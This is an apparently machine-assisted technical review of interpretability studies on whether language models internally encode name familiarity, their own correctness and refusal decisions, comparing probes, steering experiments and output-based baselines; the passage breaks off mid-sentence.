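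When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "basketball". On this account, a chat model declines by default, and recognising a name switches that default off. This would also explain why Haiku guessed pickleball for Batkin when the researchers removed the chat formatting.

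The account does not require a separate mechanism for making things up. This is consistent with *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which found features for the language of refusal but none that marks an invented answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it refuse the Jordan question. Most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activations, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They got a satisfying map for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes.

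### Steering within the natural range

The strength of these interventions matters because a strong enough one can change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions. Steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. (The original rule, which looks for stock phrases of refusal, gave 92% with steering.) The effect is therefore real, but steering pushed the feature's activation to about 118, compared with a maximum of 31.7 on 400 unsteered questions. When they instead set it to 15.5, which is high but within the normal range, the share declined went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change small enough to be chance.

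Che and Li then swapped feature values between questions. Suppose a model declines a question about an unknown name but answers a matched one about a known name. If the feature produces the difference, copying its value from the first question into the second should make the model decline the second, and the reverse swap should make it answer the first. They tested the two published features this way, along with a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. The table gives the share of the natural gap in declining that each swap accounted for.

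| What they exchanged | Model | Made known names look unknown | Made unknown names look known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Broader direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Broader direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero. The broader direction has a larger effect, which differs between the models. In Llama, giving the direction an ordinary value is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, declining depends heavily on the direction, but the direction alone produces little of it.

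These tests changed only one token, which may understate the effect. Che and Li found that removing a general refusal direction at one token reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues' change to the weights is closer to removing the direction everywhere, and it greatly reduced refusals. It is the best remaining evidence that the single feature matters in normal operation, though removing a direction from the whole network can also remove other information that lies along it.

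Other groups have had mixed results. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about real ones. Steering along it made the model refuse less and invent more. Multiplying an unknown-name feature by up to 50 had no effect on refusals. That feature may have acted too late to affect them, because it was in layer 22, after the attribute-fetching heads that Ferrando and colleagues identified in layers 18 and 20.

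*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) found a similar recognition feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering with this feature did not make refusals match the model's knowledge any better. Removing 200 features together raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to zero.

The strongest replication is on Gemma-4-12B, in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026). Brzezinka took the difference between the model's average hidden states for 42 famous Polish athletes and those for 42 obscure and 42 invented ones. Shifting the hidden states along this difference towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" cut refusals on the others from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist.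 Shifts of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical. Brzezinka applied the shift at every token, including those of the answer, and points out that this shows the direction can control refusals without showing that it normally does.

Together, the experiments make it very likely that recognising a name can affect whether a chat model answers. They don't support the simpler idea that a single feature determines whether it does.

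Some models also seem to distinguish real names from invented ones internally without refusing to answer. Brzezinka tested the largest model from each of three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, and none refused once in 1,600 answers, although probes separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Even Gemma-4-12B's refusals depended on more than recognition. It refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities, as one would expect if its training had made it especially cautious about biographies.

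### Familiar names and missing facts

Recognising a name is different from knowing the fact a question asks for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their group, it said it could not confidently name one.

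The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson's name, and the "can't answer" features led to an apology. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy's name, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan's, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model then had to produce some title, and a famous deep learning paper is a sensible guess for someone who works in that field. When the researchers suppressed the recognition features strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

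The mechanism appears to detect familiarity, which is a proxy for knowledge. The proxy often works because the texts that make a name familiar usually contain facts about it. It fails when a name appears many times in the training data but the model hasn't learned the fact being asked about.

That can happen often in small models. Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares familiarity with accuracy in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. To measure familiarity, it uses a probe that distinguishes famous athletes from invented ones. To measure accuracy, it has each model describe the 42 famous athletes five times, and counts an athlete as correct only if all five descriptions pass.

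| Model size (parameters) | Probe AUROC | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it could not describe a single athlete reliably. A typical mistake was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credit him with a world championship he never won. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models refused only twice in total. Telling famous names from invented ones is an easy test, so recognition may still improve with model size in ways these scores can't measure.

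The labels in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment have the same limitation. A player counts as known once the model gets two facts right, even if it would get the third wrong. Tamoyan and colleagues found that such partial knowledge is common in Gemma 2 2B.

Unfamiliar names don't always lead to a refusal either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that models often answer questions about invented subjects, and that how often they do so depends on which of 15 relations the question is about. It proposes that for some relations, one simple formula approximately converts a subject's hidden state into the attribute asked about. The model can then compute a plausible answer for any name, just as a surname might suggest a nationality, which makes the gap in its knowledge harder to detect.

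Teaching a model to refuse also works less well when it has real associations with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a LLaMA model trained to refuse in cases where its errors were unconnected to such associations. The model refused in 82% of new cases of this kind, but in only 28% of cases where the error came from something it knew.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a more direct signal of whether the model would answer correctly. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they compared features just before right and wrong answers about films, cities and songs, excluding refusals. The best feature predicted which answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active in passages about things nobody had yet disclosed or established, such as a news report on a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

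## The case that the signal describes the question, not the model

Probes predict success well on many sets of questions, but their accuracy does not show whether the predictions depend on what the model knows or on features of the question. Suppose a probe gives a low score to a question about a minor wrestler. The score may be low because the model has learned nothing about him, or because the question looks like one about an obscure person, which any other reader could notice. If the model has learned something false about him, the probe may give a high score to a wrong answer.

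Sceptics have built two independent arguments on these possibilities. The first is that a hidden state can't settle whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world as well as on the model. The second is that if an outsider who sees the same question can predict the result equally well, we learn little about this model in particular from the prediction.

### Mistakes that look like knowledge

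If a model's training data ends on a Monday and a town's mayor resigns on Tuesday, the model will compute the same hidden states and give the same name when asked on either day who the mayor is. No probe of those states could therefore distinguish Monday's right answer from Tuesday's wrong one. Hidden states can carry evidence that usually accompanies a right answer, such as a strong association between a town and a name. But correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, and Vladimir Kazei argues in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that a model need not represent that relation.

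Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that arise in the same way as correct answers. They first titled their paper *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* and later revised it as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* The figures below come from the revised version. They gave 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. A model may wrongly complete this sentence with Chicago because Obama's name appears so often near that city's in its training data. If the sentence is about Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about, the model may still write Portland.

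To separate these two kinds of mistake, the researchers stopped the attention heads from carrying information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the answer as an associated error, one that draws on what the model has learned about the subject. They counted the other wrong answers as unassociated errors. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

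The researchers then trained classifiers to tell 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 errors of a single kind and tested them on 200 new examples of each. The table gives the AUROC.

| What the classifier used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
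| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every method detected unassociated errors easily but associated ones only with difficulty. The refusal training mentioned earlier had a similar result. Llama refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had been answering correctly.

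Part of the overlap follows from the way the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if the name influenced the output more than it did for an average correct answer, so classifiers based on attention were bound to have trouble telling these errors from correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, also affected both groups in similar ways. They did not use those measurements to sort the errors, but the measurements are hardly independent of the sorting.

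An AUROC of 0.69 is also above the 0.5 expected by chance. The paper's revised title, which says that the states "mainly" reflect recall, fits the numbers better than the first version's conclusion that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". Associated errors are also less common than unassociated ones. For the most popular subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors, 34% were unassociated errors and 52% were correct. For the least popular, only 1% were associated errors. A probe that caught only unassociated errors would still catch most mistakes, but it would miss those based on real associations with well-known subjects, which readers may find most convincing.

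A probe trained to detect correctness may instead track the model's opinion of its own answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests which of the two a probe tracks. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered a large set of maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question, asked the model whether it believed each one, and dropped the pair if either judgement was uncertain. The model's opinion usually matches the truth, so the test depends on the cases where they differ. These are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed, as when it calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then confirms the result.

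Lu subtracted the average hidden state at the end of wrong answers from the average at the end of right answers, and used the difference as a direction. This direction tended to score wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones. When Lu fitted it on maths and tested it on films, or the reverse, the probability of that ordering ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across eight tests. A direction that tracked correctness would have given a probability below 0.5.

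These cases were chosen because the model's judgement failed, and such a probe can still work well on ordinary answers, where the model's judgement is mostly right. Lu also tested only linear directions built from averages. Still, the part of the signal that carried over from one subject to the other was closer to the model's opinion than to the truth.

### Refusing and being right

Kazei compared correctness with a model's decision to refuse, which the model does have to represent. The main test used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones, and 488 about events after the models' training data ended. The obscure facts were included because, if all the hard questions concerned recent events, a classifier could identify them just by detecting a year such as 2025.

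Each probe, trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, had to beat the best of four classifiers without access to hidden states. One classifier used the words of the question, another used features such as its length and any year it mentioned, a third used its subject, and the fourth used a label for its likely difficulty. The table gives the probe's gain in accuracy over the best classifier for Qwen3-1.7B.

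| What the probe predicted | Questions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | All | +2.4 |
| Correct answer | Before the cutoff | +3.0 |
| Correct answer | Obscure, before the cutoff | −2.5 |
| Refusal instead of a wrong answer | All that it refused or got wrong | +7.4 |
| Refusal instead of a wrong answer | After the cutoff only | +9.6 |

The correctness results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of those gains is clearly different from zero. The refusal results varied by only about 2 points, and the gain for refusal in Gemma 2 2B was 16.3 points.

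Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model does. The network computes the first word of the reply from the last hidden state, so if that word begins a refusal, the state must contain the decision to refuse. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the direction the probe found corresponded to variants of the word "as". The probe may therefore be detecting the next word rather than an earlier judgement that the model doesn't know the answer.

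Steering experiments support that reading. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and added the refusal direction to the hidden states, at about 0.9 times the states' length. The model then opened 97% of its replies with refusal wording, but only 30% of all replies ended up as refusals. In the rest, it went on to answer. Making the model start with those words, without changing its hidden states, produced refusals at about the same rate. Steering along the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

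In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model declines by default, but Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after the cutoff, and it attempted every obscure question about earlier facts. Kazei suggests that later training determines which default a model has.

Hidden states added much more to predictions of correctness for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B, whose results alone could suggest that they add almost nothing. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, Llama's hidden states added 24.9 points over the best text classifier, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, they added 21.3 points, compared with 9.6. Most of Llama's gain remained after Kazei removed the refusals, and the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to a different set of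 questions. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

Kazei thinks the most likely cause is a stage in Llama 3's training in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the training. If Kazei is right, though, the argument about truth is limited, because training can make it useful for a model to represent something close to its own correctness, even though a model doesn't need to represent correctness itself.

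Llama's large gain may also arise because the text classifiers had only a few hundred questions to learn from. With so few, they could hardly judge whether a name was famous. A better-informed reader could judge this without access to Llama, and might close part of the gap.

### How well an outsider predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. One used Llama's own hidden states. The other used vectors from a separate sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than Llama. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the classifier using the encoder's vectors reached an AUROC of 0.826, and the one using Llama's hidden states reached 0.888.

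The encoder can't have stored most of the answers, so it must rely on features of the questions. Seo and colleagues identify several. Llama got nearly all the questions right in some of ParaRel's subject areas and nearly all of them wrong in others, so the subject area is often enough to predict whether it was right. In other datasets, some questions offer two options, so a guess is right half the time. Some answer keys are also incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have correct answers missing from the key.

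When the researchers trained the classifiers on some subject areas and tested them on others, the encoder's score fell to 0.576 and that of Llama's hidden states to 0.703. The gap between them roughly doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign that information about the model matters more once the shortcuts are gone. But the encoder's lower score also left much more room for improvement. Llama's hidden states closed about 35% of the distance from the encoder's score to a perfect one in the original test and about 30% in the harder one, so by that measure their contribution hardly changed.

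In both tests, the encoder missed part of the signal. That part may not be specific to Llama, because a network as small as the encoder contains little information about which people and places are obscure. Another large model would be a fairer comparison.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own success and each other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness.

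Those two numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been as accurate as either predictor. Because neither predictor beat that baseline, the comparison had little chance of revealing private knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had tested for such knowledge more directly, using only questions that exactly one of two models got right, and found a small difference.

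When the predictors could see the answers too, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which is plausible, since a model that knows the right answer can grade any model's work. They then trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models to make what they call a generalised correctness model. It predicted which of Qwen3-8B's own answers were right with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had not seen in training, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on that model.

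A predictor can therefore perform well without access to the model it is evaluating, and even without being told which model that is. In a version given the question and the chosen letter, omitting the model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. However, the generalised model had eight times as much training data as the specific ones. It also evaluated finished answers, which is easier than predicting success from the question alone. Because these predictors are retrained networks that take text as input, their results don't rule out private information in the hidden states of an unaltered model.

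### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), directly tests whether a model has privileged knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that an outside observer of the same question can't obtain. *Looking Inward* (2024) uses a similar comparison in its definition of introspection, but applies it to predictions of a model's behaviour in general.

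For each target model, the researchers trained several probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the hidden states of different models that had read the same question. The targets were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and a further test added Qwen-3-32B. The datasets Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, while MATH and GSM1K test mathematics.

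On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage over another model's. Gemma's states predicted its own factual answers slightly better than any other model's states did, by about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside predictors of the other models' answers, which suggests that Gemma encodes questions more usefully, not that it has special knowledge of itself.

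Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison can hide private knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions with these results:

| Result | Questions | Is a guess that A matches B right? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Yes |
| Both wrong | 30 | Yes |
| Only A right | 10 | No |
| Only B right | 10 | No |

A predictor that uses B's results as its predictions for A is right on 80 of the 100 questions, even though it has no information about A itself. It is wrong on all 20 questions where the models differ. A probe trained on B's hidden states has a weaker form of the same advantage, because those states partly predict B's results. In the real data, pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

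The researchers therefore trained the probes on all kinds of questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If they had trained only on those questions, a probe on B's hidden states could have learned to predict whether B was right and reverse that prediction for A.

On these questions, the target's own hidden states outperformed the best outsider in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The paper reports an advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the gap between the best outsider and a perfect score, so the gain in AUROC is smaller. With Qwen-3-32B among the outsiders, the AUROC gain ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and seven of the nine gains were statistically significant. At the best layer, it ranged from 0.030 to 0.081.

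From these figures, one can calculate that the probes on the target's own hidden states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, averaged over layers, and those on the best outsiders about 0.48 to 0.56. Such scores are too low to predict individual answers reliably. The test also favours the target, because an outside probe that partly tracks whether the outsider itself succeeds will be wrong whenever the two models differ. Its score can then fall below 0.5, leaving a gap even if the target's own probe barely beats chance.

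Such a gap can appear consistently, though, only if the hidden states contain something specific to each model. If every probe detected only the difficulty that all models share, a probe could have an advantage on the disagreements only by measuring that difficulty more accurately. The test may even understate the model-specific part of the signal, because the probes were trained on all the questions, and shared difficulty is the easier cue for most of them.

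The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. This is about where one would expect it if it comes from looking up facts, because models retrieve information about a subject in the early and middle layers. Much of the probes' overall success also depended on the subject matter. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

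On MATH, the target's own hidden states did slightly worse than the best outsider's for all four models, by about 0.01 or less. On GSM1K, the outsiders usually led by a larger margin, though each comparison between the three smaller models involved only 142 to 216 disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure determines how hard it is, and that any capable model can detect that structure. Another explanation is that these models wrote out their working, in up to 2,048 tokens. As with GPT-OSS-20B's long reasoning, much of the outcome may still have been undecided when the probe read the hidden state, which would leave little private information to find.

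The strong form of the ownership argument, that models carry no private information about their own correctness, is therefore probably wrong for factual recall. Gottesman and Geva's training experiment is further evidence against it, because no outsider reading a subject's name could tell that Llama2-7B had just been trained on it. The weaker form is well supported. On an ordinary test set, anyone with a good model and a record of past results can match most of a probe's accuracy. For mathematics, nobody has yet shown that the target model's own hidden states add any predictive information before it starts to answer.

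Private information of this kind seems to reflect how readily the model retrieves something about a subject, so it would not answer the argument about truth. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace has retrieved something readily, but the answer is wrong. Another model with different training data might catch that mistake more reliably than a probe on the first model's hidden states.

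## Whether hidden states know more than the answer shows

An outsider who reads only the question can predict much of what a probe predicts. The model's own output is a harder baseline for a probe to beat, because the network computes it from the same hidden states. Without seeing those states, someone can read the answer, look up the probability the model gave each token, ask again to see whether the answer changes, or show the model a proposed answer and record P(True). If one of these methods separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a probe does, there is little reason to examine the hidden states.

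For a one-word answer, the output can't carry more information than the hidden state that produced it, so researchers disagree about how much is lost. Some think models store a good deal of knowledge that never reaches the output. Others think nearly all of it reaches the output probabilities, and that researchers miss it because they look only at the word the model writes.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

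Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on hidden states at what they call the exact answer token, the word that decides whether an answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, which lies on a river". They compared the probes with output probabilities and P(True), and used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. They concluded that a model sometimes encodes the correct answer while writing a wrong one. On new datasets, though, their probes generalised little better than output probabilities.

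Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition that experiments can test. For a given question, they list correct answers, including different wordings, and plausible wrong ones. Any method that scores answers then has a value

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

*K* works like an AUROC for a single question. Because both answers in a pair belong to the same question, a method can't score well just by recognising easy questions. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its hidden states has a higher average *K* than every score based on its output probabilities, and the gap is larger than chance would explain.

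One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
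| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When sampled, the model would answer BMW about three times in four. The probe ranks the two correct answers highest, although "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group" and even the top answer scores below 0.5.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the reference answer when it was missing. For every model and every type of question, the probe had a higher average *K* than the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Its lead over the best of these averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B,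 the lead was 12.5%. These percentages are relative, so if the best output score averaged 0.50, a 40% lead would put the probe at 0.70.

P(True) was the best output score every time, and without it Llama's gap would have been considerably larger. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends on which output scores researchers test. The definition requires a probe to beat every output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested three. They also trained the probe on labelled answers but did not fit the output scores to them.

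For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced a correct one. There may be a simpler explanation for part of this result. The reference answers came from a database, in standard wording, while the wrong ones came from random sampling. The probe's training data had a similar contrast, because the correct examples were greedy answers and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A probe that favoured ordinary-looking names would have had some advantage.

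Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, while choosing the answer the model was most likely to write raised it to 22.3%. The comparison did not include P(True). If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%, so many of the correct answers it can identify never appear in the samples.

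*Revealing economic facts* (2025) makes a similar claim about economic statistics. In language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. But a written number is the weakest output to compare with. Training on known values also lets the linear model correct a consistent error, such as estimates that are always too high, while the written answers get no such correction.

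### A verdict lost at the threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked where information is lost between a model's hidden states and its written answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

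A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data. Whether a conclusion is valid doesn't depend on the model, so this experiment tests whether the hidden states encode the correct answer, not whether they predict the model's own success.

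The researchers then looked at the last step of the computation. To choose the next token, the network gives every candidate token a raw score, or logit, by multiplying the final hidden state *h* by a weight vector for that token. The margin is the difference between two of these:

*m* = logit of YES − logit of NO = *u*·*h*

where *u* is the weight vector for YES minus the one for NO. A model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. The margin also gives the ratio of the two probabilities, because YES is *e*ᵐ times as likely as NO. Suppose *m* is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.3 for an invalid one. YES is then 33 times as likely as NO in the first case and 10 times in the second. The model writes YES both times, but the margins still put the conclusions in the right order.

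Every margin was positive, and their average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but margins still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold from zero to about 2.93, so that an answer counted as YES only if YES was about 19 times as likely as NO. This raised accuracy to 81% on structures not used to set the threshold. Putting four worked examples in the prompt similarly raised accuracy to 81.4%, shifting the average margin almost exactly to zero while largely preserving the order.

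The gap was much smaller in the larger Qwen3 models.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO, but the 8B model's margins still contained the information missing from those answers.

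The correction doesn't work equally well for every prompt. A threshold fitted on one wording gave accuracies between 63% and 83% on others. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement (AUROC 0.03), which moving the threshold can't fix.

The probe partly detects how plausible a conclusion is, not just whether it follows logically. On the same 0.6B model, a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, because many invalid conclusions are implausible by themselves. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two things without changing the words, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so the model also computes something about whether the conclusion follows.

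### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the margin suggests one of three diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold, or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

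By this test, Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic problems was mostly miscalibration. The probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest, and this difference measures the information in the hidden states that the margin misses. Even the 0.008 difference is probably above zero, though only just.

The researchers also tried a task in which the wording of a candidate answer gives no clue to whether it is correct. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model must classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths. On paths of four to six moves, the signal was close to absent, with the margin of Qwen3-0.6B scoring 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70.

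That last result fits the sceptical conclusion poorly. The margin scores only 0.09 above chance while the probe scores 0.20 above it, so more than half of the signal the probe detects is missing from the output. Villuri and colleagues report that the output contains most of what others call hidden knowledge, which holds for their logic problems but not for this task.

A badly placed threshold also can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the candidate answers, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. P(True) is similar to the margin, since both use the probability of a one-word verdict on a proposed answer. The probe's lead over P(True) would therefore count as concealment, unless a better-worded question or a trained combination of output scores eliminated it. Concealment may be greater in factual recall than in logical checking, but nobody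 has run both tests on the same models and questions.

### What the visible answer gives away

Most studies of correctness let the model write an answer freely and then probe its hidden states. Villuri and colleagues also did this, by asking models to write the conclusion of a proof instead of judging one. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

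On the 4B model's answers, the text features predicted correctness in new settings with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, against 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The text features did better because the models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot in the text. When the researchers graded by matching keywords, the text features and the probe scored about the same, at 0.870 and 0.856, but keyword matching counted 15.7% of answers as correct when only 5.5% met the strict standard. A probe trained on such labels partly learns which answers contain the keywords.

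This experiment is an easy case for the sceptics because so few answers were correct and the failures were so obvious. The candidates in *Inside-Out* were all short names, so completeness and format could have helped a probe much less there. But the experiment shows that a high probe score on written answers is not evidence of hidden knowledge until someone has checked how well the visible text alone predicts correctness.

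A fairer test gives the baseline all the information available outside the hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a classifier that combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, agreement between samples and the model's explicit confidence. They then added the hidden states and measured how much the classifier's AUROC improved on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

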